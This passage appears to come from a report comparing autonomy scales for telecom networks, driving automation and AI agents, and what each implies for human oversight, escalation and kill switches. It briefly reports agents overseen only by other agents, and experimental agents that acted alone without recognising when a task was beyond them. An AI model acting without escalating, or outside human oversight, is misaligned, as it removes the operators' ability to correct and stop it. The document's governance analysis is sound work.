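Of these, operators are most familiar with copilots. Many operators are already preparing their organisations to use them, Reindl and Klas said in an interview about the NGMN report for Fierce Network's *NGMN*.

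An operator could make a supervised agent fully autonomous by removing the checkpoints, without changing the software. The agent's category would then reflect the operator's earlier decision about oversight, as in NGMN's phased approach. ETSI does not match the three kinds of agent to levels 0 to 5, and its study is not binding.

ETSI allows a "supervised" agent to be overseen by another agent rather than a person. Under ETSI's approach to escalation, an agent that meets a task beyond its scope or authority passes it to a more capable or supervisory agent. One ETSI workflow mentions a human operator only as an example of what could happen if no available agent will take the task. A fully autonomous agent may also trigger actions that a supervised agent carries out, so an approval step can come later in the chain.

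### What happens when a problem reaches an engineer

NGMN reviewed the work of standards bodies and open-source projects and found that existing frameworks do not cover in enough depth how engineers receive escalations from agents, or how they check, override or adjust an agent's decisions while it is running. NGMN worries that each operator will improvise, leading to inconsistent safety practices. It describes this as a perceived gap and acknowledges that some of the gaps it lists may already have solutions.

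Engineers also still lack many of the screens they will need to state intents, approve proposals and intervene in exceptional cases, according to NGMN. Level 4 depends on these screens, because people are supposed to handle the exceptions. Some operators estimate that with enough automation they could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without a person, according to TM Forum's March report. Engineers would handle the other 5%, which would presumably include the hardest faults, and would see fewer ordinary ones.

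TM Forum has begun to specify new roles and processes for the staff of autonomous networks. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, approved a meeting in June 2026 to discuss agent communication protocols, and a working group that covers human-in-the-loop interactions may follow. NGMN's first recommendation to its member operators is to define their requirements for how people and agents interact.

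3GPP's TS 28.100 allows a level to cover one domain or several together, and does not require human oversight in either case. The alliance, however, has the impression that 3GPP's levels stop at the boundaries between domains and assume human oversight beyond them.

### 3GPP's unfinished work on 6G agents

3GPP has issued a Release 19 edition of TS 28.100, which NGMN cites, but most of its work on agents is for 6G and still in progress. SA1, the working group for service requirements, has finished its study of how 6G might use AI agents, and it began standardisation work in February 2026. It defines an AI agent as an automated system that pursues a particular goal for someone or something else, "autonomously or not".

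TM Forum's glossary instead defines an "autonomous agent", which acts "without direct human intervention". An agent that recommends a repair and waits for an engineer would meet SA1's definition but not TM Forum's. Huawei, CMCC and Ericsson quoted both definitions in their February proposal and argued that network management needed its own term. They distinguished agents in the management system from agents in the network and from outside applications. TS 28.100 covers management work, so its levels would presumably apply only to agents in the management system. The proposal is a company draft that leaves the name "management agent" open to revision and the interaction between agents for further study.

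Another group, SA2, is responsible for the overall design of 6G. According to *6G progress on Multi-Agent collaboration*, a slide deck by Liang of ZTE and Yu of China Telecom, the group is discussing how agents could help run the network and how the network could carry traffic between agents on phones, cars and robots. One of the two designs under discussion would add agents to the core network as new functions, and the other would put them in a separate AI domain. The slides are a company view of the work rather than an agreed 3GPP position.

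They count more than 25 uses for agents among 62 AI use cases, and over 80% of the agent cases involve communication between different domains. None of the six requirements they list concerns a person approving or stopping an agent's action. The closest requires the network to check who is entitled to send it an intent, which controls who may give instructions but not what the agent does with them. 3GPP plans to decide in early 2027 whether to refer to the Internet Engineering Task Force's agent protocols, and to settle the details by the third quarter.

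### Two scales with the same numbers

NGMN has adopted TM Forum's scale and also published its own. NGMN's *Cloud-Native Next Chapter* (March 2026) defines levels of AI adoption from 1 to 5, which measure how ready an operator's staff, procedures and software are for AI. At level 1, employees use AI for jobs such as drafting documentation and summarising tickets. At level 3, agents plan and adapt sequences of tasks with minimal human oversight.

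The scales differ most at the top. NGMN describes level 4 of AI adoption as "fully autonomous", which is TM Forum's label for level 5. Level 5 of AI adoption adds company-wide governance, including audits and policies written as code, whereas TM Forum's level 5 leaves people with little or nothing to do. An operator that announces "level 4" and cites NGMN could therefore mean level 4 on either scale.

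*Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, May 2026) treats the adoption scale as a measure of network autonomy. Soldani describes level 3 of this scale as the highest the most advanced networks currently reach, and sets a target of "NGMN Level 4" within a "Level 5 governance framework". He means that agents would act without approval of each action, while people set the objectives and the thresholds for exceptions. A reader who knows only TM Forum's scale could easily take "level 5 governance" to mean governance without people.

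Soldani's legal argument centered on this combination. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and he counted AI that manages mobile networks as high-risk. He saw a conflict between this requirement and level 4, and resolved it by having people oversee policies and exceptions rather than individual decisions. Whether that satisfies the law would depend on what people can see and stop, which neither level number indicates.

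Soldani also said that ETSI's study divides agents into reactive, deliberative and hybrid types, which describe how agents reason. ETSI's own taxonomy starts with who makes the decision, so his version leaves out the part relevant to oversight.

Soldani and five colleagues are more careful in their July paper. They keep the two scales separate and do not claim that their levels correspond. They no longer describe an industry-wide ceiling, and they acknowledge that their arrangement alone would not establish compliance with the AI Act. Their target is still "NGMN Level 4 within Level 5 governance", but they now specify that agents would act within set policies, people would keep authority over exceptions and over an agent's lifecycle, and the operator would have a tested way to halt the system and recover.

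## How driving automation levels compare with the 3GPP scale

Car engineers used levels from 0 to 5 several years before 3GPP did, and people who know the driving scale may expect the telecom levels to mean the same. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first published the driving scale in 2014 in a document called J3016. SAE largely adopted the levels of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a level for full automation.

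SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition, came out in September. It keeps the six levels but describes them in plainer terms. Level 3, previously "conditional driving automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a person needed after an alert or an obvious malfunction. SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent text of the 2021 edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and lists it as due for revision.

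### The driving task, fallback and operating conditions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases each level on how people and the system divide the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel, so a car would not reach a higher level by choosing its own destination.

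The system also has to do its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking may prevent a crash, but a car with no other automation is at level 0 because the driver still does all the sustained driving.

The definition also includes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which a driving system is designed to work. Its last element is fallback, which covers what happens, and who has to act, when the system fails or leaves that domain. Whoever has to act may not be the one a court would blame.

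| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

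At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. From level 3 upwards, it does the entire driving task while it is switched on.

Driving automation levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle with adaptive cruise control at level 1, a motorway assistant at level 2, a traffic jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. The level in use at any moment depends on which of these features the driver has switched on.

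### What the person must do at levels 2, 3 and 4

At level 2, the person is still driving. The system steers and controls the speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver must therefore watch the road throughout, supervise the system and take over immediately when necessary, whether or not the car gives a warning.

At level 3, the person can stop supervising but has to remain available. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, limits the term to someone who is qualified and able to drive. For example, if a level 3 traffic jam feature encounters a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then takes over and steers around the scene. Some failures, such as broken suspension, come without a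 request, and the person should notice and respond to those too. Experiments on drivers taking back control have tested how realistic these expectations are.

At level 4, the person is a passenger. The system must be able to perform the fallback itself and bring the vehicle to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a level 4 motorway feature may ask the passenger to resume driving before the motorway ends. If the passenger is asleep, the car has to stop safely by itself.

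A system remains at level 3 if it can pull onto the hard shoulder when there is one but needs a person when there isn't. A system that occasionally relies on a person at a remote centre to perform the fallback also remains at level 3. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 therefore depends on the cases in which the system needs a person to perform the fallback, even if these are rare.

People may also have less immediate control at level 4. A level 3 system is expected to hand over as soon as the person asks, but a level 4 system may wait, for instance until the car has finished a tight bend.

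### Levels and conditions vary separately

The level alone is a poor guide to how difficult the driving is. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks where nothing can get in the way. A level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has to be much more capable. SAE International therefore requires both the level and the operational design domain to accurately describe any feature from level 1 to level 4.

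For the same reason, SAE calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that level 4 is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than level 3. The levels are still ordered in a narrower sense, because the system's share of the work never falls as the number rises.

Only level 5 removes the limit on conditions. A level 5 system must be able to drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, because a person would have to stop too. SAE also allows legal and business limits, so a system that could drive on every road in the United States would still qualify if the law kept it from crossing into Canada.

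### The two scales side by side

The 3GPP scale rates each scenario and scope separately, so a system that needs human involvement in the countryside but not in cities could have two levels, whereas a driving feature that works only in cities has one level and a limited domain.

| | SAE J3016 | 3GPP TS 28.100 |
|---|---|---|
| What people and the system divide | The driving task and fallback | Execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent handling |
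| What receives a level | A driving feature while it is on | One scenario within one management scope |
| Who responds when the system fails | The driver at levels 0 to 2, a fallback-ready user at level 3, the system at levels 4 and 5 | No fallback role at any level, though a human reviewed decision overrides a conflicting one from the system |
| How operating conditions enter | As a separate statement of the operational design domain | Through the choice of scenario and scope |
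| What level 5 requires | All driving and fallback, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | All five task categories, in every scenario and scope |
| What determines the level | The manufacturer's design intent | Who does each task in the workflow |

The entry on failure concerns fallback, which differs from fault management, one of 3GPP's scenarios. A network management system deals with broken base stations as part of its ordinary work, much as a driving system deals with obstacles in the road. Fallback is needed when the system doing the work fails or reaches its limits. TS 28.100 has no counterpart to the person who must then take over.

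The last row matters most when people supervise a new system. A manufacturer may test a level 4 car with a safety driver who watches constantly and intervenes when needed. SAE International still classifies the feature as level 4 because the manufacturer designed it that way, and says that calling it level 2 would be incorrect. NGMN, however, would call a level 4 network supervised this way "effectively L3".

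SAE also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would make it unclear who is supposed to do what. 3GPP lets evaluators devise numerical scores for systems within the same level.

3GPP defines an autonomous network as one that can govern itself, while SAE avoids the word "autonomous" for driving because even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and follow their users' commands. By SAE's standard, a level 5 network that acts on an operator's intent would not be autonomous either.

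### Level 3 on the road and in the network

When a car's level 3 traffic jam feature is driving on a motorway, the person in the driver's seat does none of the driving. They don't have to watch the road or approve lane changes, but they have to be able to take over within seconds.

In radio coverage optimisation at 3GPP's level 3, people do much more of the work than in level 3 driving. They share most of the analysis and the choice of remedy with the system, write its rules and check the results. However, nobody has to be ready to take over when the system adjusts an antenna. The engineers may have written its rules a week earlier and be off duty at the time.

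In a car, the system and the person take turns, and the person matters most when the system reaches its limits, whereas in a network people can contribute long before the system acts. A network operator that assumed "level 3" meant the same in both would expect its software to alert an engineer when it detects an unfamiliar fault, and to keep the network stable until the engineer responds. The operator could buy or build software that does this, but a 3GPP level 3 rating would not guarantee it.

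The scales also differ in the step from level 3 to level 4. The car's system takes over the fallback, while its ordinary driving role stays the same. The network's system takes over all analysis and decisions and begins to help with intents, with no change in who responds if it fails.

If the scales were matched by how much of the ordinary work the system does, driving level 3 would be closer to 3GPP's level 4, where the system does everything from data collection to adjustment. Even this match is loose, because a driving system at level 3 must request help in time for a person to respond, and 3GPP has no such condition at level 4.

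### Why driving levels seem to assign oversight

SAE International's driving levels look like rules about supervision because each one gives the person a role, as driver, fallback-ready user or passenger. Its 2026 descriptions explicitly require "continual driver supervision" at levels 1 and 2.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) treats fallback in the driving scale as the degree of human oversight, but fallback is only part of oversight. At level 2 the driver supervises, which the scale counts under watching the road, and at level 3 a person provides the fallback without supervising. A scale for AI agents that borrowed only the fallback column would not distinguish a person who watches from one who waits to be called.

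SAE intended the levels to be useful to lawmakers. The purposes listed in the 2021 edition include clarifying the driver's role and settling the scope of laws and regulations. The German levels that SAE adopted came from a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation.

But SAE does not claim to impose duties. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the original 2014 edition, described the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The 2021 edition repeats this almost word for word and adds that it sets no requirements, so a feature does not count as unsafe merely because it falls short of level 4. SAE likewise describes the 2026 edition as a taxonomy and "not a safety standard".

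The roles in J3016 describe what the design expects of a person, so someone who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving is still the fallback-ready user. J3016 leaves lawmakers to decide what that person must do, how the car should check, and who is liable if nobody responds.

### How the law divides responsibility

Some regulators have used SAE's levels directly. In 2016, US federal guidance made manufacturers responsible for classifying their own systems under SAE's definitions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The federal road safety agency would review each classification and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that their technology met SAE's description of level 4 or 5 before they could test cars without a driver.

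Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has its own categories. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Some self-driving features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While the feature is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but must take over after a formal demand. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for the vehicle. The government planned to implement the Act in stages and finish in the second half of 2027.

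These categories don't exactly match SAE's. A user-in-charge closely resembles SAE's fallback-ready user at level 3. But a level 4 motorway feature in a private car could also have a user-in-charge, because someone has to drive after the motorway ends. SAE would call that person a passenger while the feature is on, but the Act could still require them to respond to a demand. The self-driving test also depends on whether the vehicle drives safely, which is not a criterion for SAE's levels.

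UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. The UN body responsible announced it as a regulation for level 3 vehicles, but its requirements describe functions rather than levels. The car must check that the driver is present and available, and ask the driver to take over when it nears its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The UN requires this kind of stop, whereas SAE regards it as a backup outside its levels.

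In January 2023, an amendment raised the regulation's maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour. This allowed such a system to drive in many more conditions, but the driver still had to take over on request.

China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that a broader UN measure, the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, received formal approval in June 2026. Such regulations take effect only once countries write them into their own rules.

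### California's freeway ban on Waymo

A regulator can also restrict the conditions under which a vehicle may drive itself without changing its automation level. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from driving on the state's freeways. The ban covered both its permit to carry the public and its permit for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

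The department cited two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving.

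Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere too, although California's order did not require this. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its freeway rides in California had already stopped once earlier in the year, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

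The ban applied to the kind of road where the problem had occurred. On other roads, the people riding in Waymo's cars were still passengers, with no duty to watch the road or take over. This fits SAE's level 4, and nothing in J3016 would lower that level because of the ban. Under the 2021 edition, a level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so poor performance does not automatically change it. The ban changed Waymo's permission to use the feature, which is separate from both the level and the conditions for which Waymo designed the feature.

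A similar restriction could change a level on the 3GPP scale. If an operator barred its software from adjusting antennas in one district and returned that work to engineers, they would be handling execution there, and the district's autonomous network level would fall.

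## Scales written for AI agents

SAE could list the parts of driving, and 3GPP could list the tasks of managing a network, because each was classifying a known kind of work. A general-purpose AI agent might research a market and then fix a company's website, so nobody can list all its tasks in advance. Scales for such agents describe in more general terms how much the agent does alone, or what remains for a person to do.

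### A scale adapted from driving

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start from the driving levels. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. That direction usually comes from one or more people, whom they call the principal, but can also come from another AI system.

| Level | What the AI system can do | What the principal does |
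|---|---|---|
| A.0: No autonomy | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: Restricted autonomy | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: Partial autonomy | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged and ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: Intermediate autonomy | Most tasks independently | Gives input for critical decisions |
| A.4: High autonomy | All tasks independently, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight when those circumstances do not hold |
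| A.5: Full autonomy | All tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

This scale uses the same numbers as the driving scale, but levels 3 and 4 give the human a different role. A person using a level 3 driving feature must take over when necessary but contributes nothing to its decisions while it is driving, whereas an A.3 agent relies on its principal for critical decisions. A level 4 car must be able to stop safely without help if it leaves its operating conditions, whereas at A.4 the principal keeps oversight for such cases.

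Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 because people have to start each task and check the output. They gave an A.3 rating to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools. They rated a Waymo car at A.4, even though it may ask for human help in unusual situations.

AlphaGo and Claude share an autonomy level, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions. The others are the complexity of the agent's goals, the range of tasks it can handle, and its efficacy, which combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. On an efficacy scale from 0 to 5, AlphaGo scores 1, Claude 3 and Waymo 4. Similarly, an agent that repairs faults on a digital twin would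 have less efficacy than the same agent on the live network, though its autonomy would be the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight to become stronger as autonomy rises, but they would also take the other three dimensions into account.

### Capability and autonomy as separate scales

An earlier scale separated what an AI system can do from the role people give it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They grade capability mostly by comparing a system with skilled adults, from "emerging" to "superhuman". A second scale describes the part that AI plays in a person's work:

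- **Level 0, no AI:** the person does everything.
- **Level 1, AI as a tool:** the person fully controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it, such as checking grammar.
- **Level 2, AI as a consultant:** the AI does a substantial part of the work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when someone asks.
- **Level 3, AI as a collaborator:** the person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals and tasks.
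- **Level 4, AI as an expert:** the AI leads, while the person gives guidance and feedback or does some of the subtasks.
- **Level 5, AI as an agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

In their account, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users still choose which level to use. For example, even when cars can drive everywhere by themselves, a driving school will need one that the learner has to drive. An organisation could also run the same system at different levels depending on the circumstances, including the risks.

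The name of level 5 can mislead, because an AI agent in the usual sense can be far from fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues' example was an autonomous personal assistant, which did not exist in 2023. They expected it to need general AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults, and assumed such a system would know when to consult people.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate autonomy from capability more sharply. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level without changing its model, tools or surroundings. They could require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

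Each level is named after the user's role. The examples in the table reflect how the products worked in June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Who plans the work | How the user keeps control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | The user | Calls on the agent, or approves its suggestions before it acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2: Collaborator | The user and the agent | Edits the agent's work and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
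| L3: Consultant | Mainly the agent | Gives advice and asks for changes | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4: Approver | The agent | Approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for approval | Devin |
| L5: Observer | The agent | Reads activity logs and can switch the agent off | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues show how the same agent would handle one request at all five levels. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

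At L1, the user decides what to read and which data to analyse. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. At L2, the agent drafts a plan that the user can rewrite. The user might assign the reading to the agent and do the data analysis themselves. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part of the work.

At L3, the agent leads. It asks the user which areas of research to explore and checks its sources with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to edit its work directly. At L4, the agent shows the user its plan for information only. It chooses the data itself and contacts the user when it needs, for example, a password or confirmation of the final report's format. At L5, the agent produces the whole report, and the user can follow its progress but cannot correct the agent.

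As the level rises, the user can intervene less often and less precisely. A user at L2 can correct a single bad reference, but a user who notices one at L5 can only stop the entire project. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it might be justified in a closed simulation, or where user intervention demonstrably makes the results worse.

Their L5 is very different from Morris and colleagues' level 5. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, qualifies as L5 because it works without user involvement, however limited its other abilities are. Morris and colleagues expected level 5 to require exceptional general ability, and expected an AI at that level to consult people when necessary, which an L5 agent has no way to do.

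Like Liu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with few tools has little agency, even if it is highly autonomous. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency. Approval belongs on the autonomy scale because designers decide whether a person must approve an action, while reversibility belongs on the agency scale because it depends on the action itself. When an operator stops requiring approval for a software update, the update does not become easier to undo.

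Feng and colleagues' scale is already in use for assessing risk, because Liu and colleagues took their five autonomy levels from it.

### What an autonomy certificate would certify

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates for agents. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a company, a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

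To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which developers argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

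A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, if a developer gives an L4 agent a tool for altering a database, the agent may face new situations in which it should seek approval. The developer would then have to renew the certificate, though renewal might be faster for a minor update.

The certificate would not establish that the agent is safe. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that can do so after a simple approval from a user. The L4 agent is less autonomous, but the risks are similar.

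A certificate would be more useful for deciding what to test. Evaluators could concentrate on the components that plan far ahead for agents at L4 and L5, and on the components that decide when and how to ask the user for agents at L2 and L3. Developers could also use certificates to choose agents that work well together. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit the team.

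The issuer would also need a way to verify the level. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with increasing help, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. They regard inspecting the agent's code, which Cihon and colleagues proposed, as only a preliminary check.

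This evaluation makes the level depend on capability again. An agent that never consults anyone and often fails would be L5 by Feng and colleagues' definition, but the evaluation would give it a lower level because it succeeds only with help. A certificate based on that result would understate how independently the agent acts.

### How the scales relate

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, distinguishes the three scales by whether they describe the agent or the user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their levels on the agent's performance of tasks, Morris and colleagues on the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues on the user's role.

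This difference explains why the two scales use the same words for different roles. For Morris and colleagues, the consultant at level 2 is the AI, which waits until someone asks for its help, while for Feng and colleagues, the consultant at L3 is the user, who advises an agent that is leading the work. "Collaborator" also appears on both scales, but Morris and colleagues place it above "consultant" and Feng and colleagues place it below.

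The division is not exact. Most of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions also give the principal something to do, and Morris and colleagues describe their levels as styles of interaction between people and AI. Lassiter and Bent group Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with evaluations that rely on capability benchmarks, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated their four systems by describing how each works.

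The compendium includes another scale that focuses on the user, from the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. Its scale has four levels of "action autonomy":

- **None:** the system only makes recommendations.
- **Low:** the system acts only if a person approves.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person stops it.
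- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

The low level corresponds to a human in the loop, and the medium level to a human on the loop. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* links these levels to the question of who is accountable when an agent spends an advertising budget without anyone reviewing each decision.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) focuses more on who decides when a person should take over. Its scale runs from L0 to L5. An agent at L2 acts by itself on well-defined parts of a task, and an agent at L3 can also decide when to hand control back to a person. At L4, the agent has continuous autonomy within constraints, but a person can override it.

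*Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies Mirsky's scale to a group of experimental agents and places them at L2. The agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. An agent that does many things alone can therefore rank fairly low on the scale if it does not know when to stop.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To qualify, an agent needed at least intermediate autonomy, which is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Staufer and colleagues matched A.3 to L2 on the scale that Feng had helped write, rather than assuming that equal numbers meant equal autonomy. Their match is debatable because at L2 the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together, whereas an agent at A.3 does most tasks independently.

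### One agent on six scales

The differences are easier to see with a single hypothetical agent that handles faults in an operator's radio network. It gathers alarms, finds the cause of a fault and chooses a repair without help. It carries out routine repairs immediately, but waits for an engineer's approval if the repair is on a list of risky changes, such as restarting the base station that serves a hospital. Engineers wrote the list and the agent's other rules, and they step in when the agent gets stuck.

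The example is the author's own, as are the ratings in the table, which come from applying each scale's definitions.

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Level 3 | The system makes some decisions and engineers make others |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | The agent plans and does the work, and the engineer approves consequential actions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | The agent does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions |
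| Morris and colleagues | Level 4 | The AI leads and the engineer guides it |
| Mirsky | L2 | The agent follows a list instead of judging for itself when to hand over |
| OECD | Low for risky repairs, medium or high for routine ones | The agent needs approval only for some actions |

The need for approval suggests level 3 on the 3GPP table. The agent decides on routine repairs and engineers have the final say on risky ones, so people and the system share the decisions. At level 4 the system would make all the decisions. The case for level 3 is stronger here than for an agent that leaves every decision to an engineer, because this agent makes some decisions under rules that people wrote.

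The rating is still a judgement. An evaluator could argue for level 4 on the grounds that the agent makes every decision and the engineer only reviews some of them. Under the text published by ETSI, people can overrule the system at any level, so a review does not rule out level 4. However, a level 4 system must also help translate intents into rules, and here the engineers write the rules. The evaluator would also need to know whether the agent predicts faults, because 3GPP's definition of level 3 for fault management includes some fault prediction.

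On Feng and colleagues' scale, the need for approval suggests L4 but doesn't establish it, because an L1 agent may also need approval before acting. The two levels differ in who plans the work and how often the agent has to ask for approval. Neither level would fit well if the operator put every repair on the risky list, because the engineer would then approve every action, as at L1, while the agent still did all the planning, as at L4.

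The level also depends on how the agent asks. If it described several possible repairs and asked the engineer which customers to prioritise, the engineer would be acting as a consultant, which suggests L3. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the approver might also be another AI agent, as with ETSI's supervised agents. The agent doing the work could then be at L4 with no human in the loop.

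The remaining ratings also depend on interpretation. An evaluator who regards routine faults as the "certain circumstances" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition could rate the agent A.4. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the agent would be more of a collaborator (level 3) if engineers regularly worked out goals with it. On Mirsky's scale, it could reach L3 if it judged the risk of each repair itself. The OECD's scale avoids some of these difficulties by rating actions separately, but the agent then has no single level. The agent's routine repairs have medium autonomy if an engineer can stop them in time, and high autonomy if nobody is involved.

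### Why the numbers cannot be exchanged

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels and Mirsky's mainly describe the agent, including what it can do alone and whether it can tell when to hand over. Feng and colleagues' levels describe whoever is using the agent. The OECD's levels describe a person's power to approve or stop a particular action. Morris and colleagues' levels describe the AI's role in relation to a person. 3GPP's levels show how people and the system divide a set of tasks.

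A change to the agent can therefore alter its level on one scale but not on another. If the developer replaced the approval step with a discussion of the options, the agent would move from L4 to L3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It would stay at level 3 on the 3GPP scale, because engineers and the system would still share the decisions.

A better model might let the agent handle rare faults that it previously had to pass to engineers. That could raise the agent from A.3 to A.4, but it would remain at L4 if engineers still had to approve the same risky changes.

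No fixed conversion could account for both changes. Staufer and colleagues match A.3 to L2, which may work as a minimum requirement for entry to their index, but the example agent is at A.3 and L4.

An operator that relied on autonomy certificates could make the same mistake. An agent with an L4 certificate may stop and wait for a person to approve a consequential action. A network engineer who confused this with 3GPP's level 4 would expect the system to make every decision itself, and might leave nobody on duty to respond.

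## The case for setting oversight by level

An organisation can avoid confusing the levels of different scales by keeping to one scale. Supporters of oversight by level would then attach safeguards to each level, so that an agent's level helps determine how people approve, monitor and stop it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that agents that only carry out predefined workflows may need little oversight, while agents that act independently may need stricter safety checks. They warn that identical rules for both would create either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps. For example, a mobile operator would waste effort if it had an engineer watch around the clock over an agent that only restarts failed servers by a fixed procedure. But a yearly review would be far too little for an agent that diagnoses unfamiliar faults and repairs them itself.

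Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent with restricted autonomy (A.1) may need only periodic review, while one with high autonomy (A.4) may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They point out that an agent gains autonomy only when people direct it less often or less closely. An engineer who approves every repair will catch some bad ones, so an operator that removes this step needs another way to catch them.

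An agent's level can also be known before the agent has any track record. An operator can require every agent allowed to act without approval to have a kill switch, and refuse to deploy any that lacks one. Suppliers then know what to build. A regulator or insurer can check that the switch exists and works without first judging how good the agent is.

### The comparison with cars and drones

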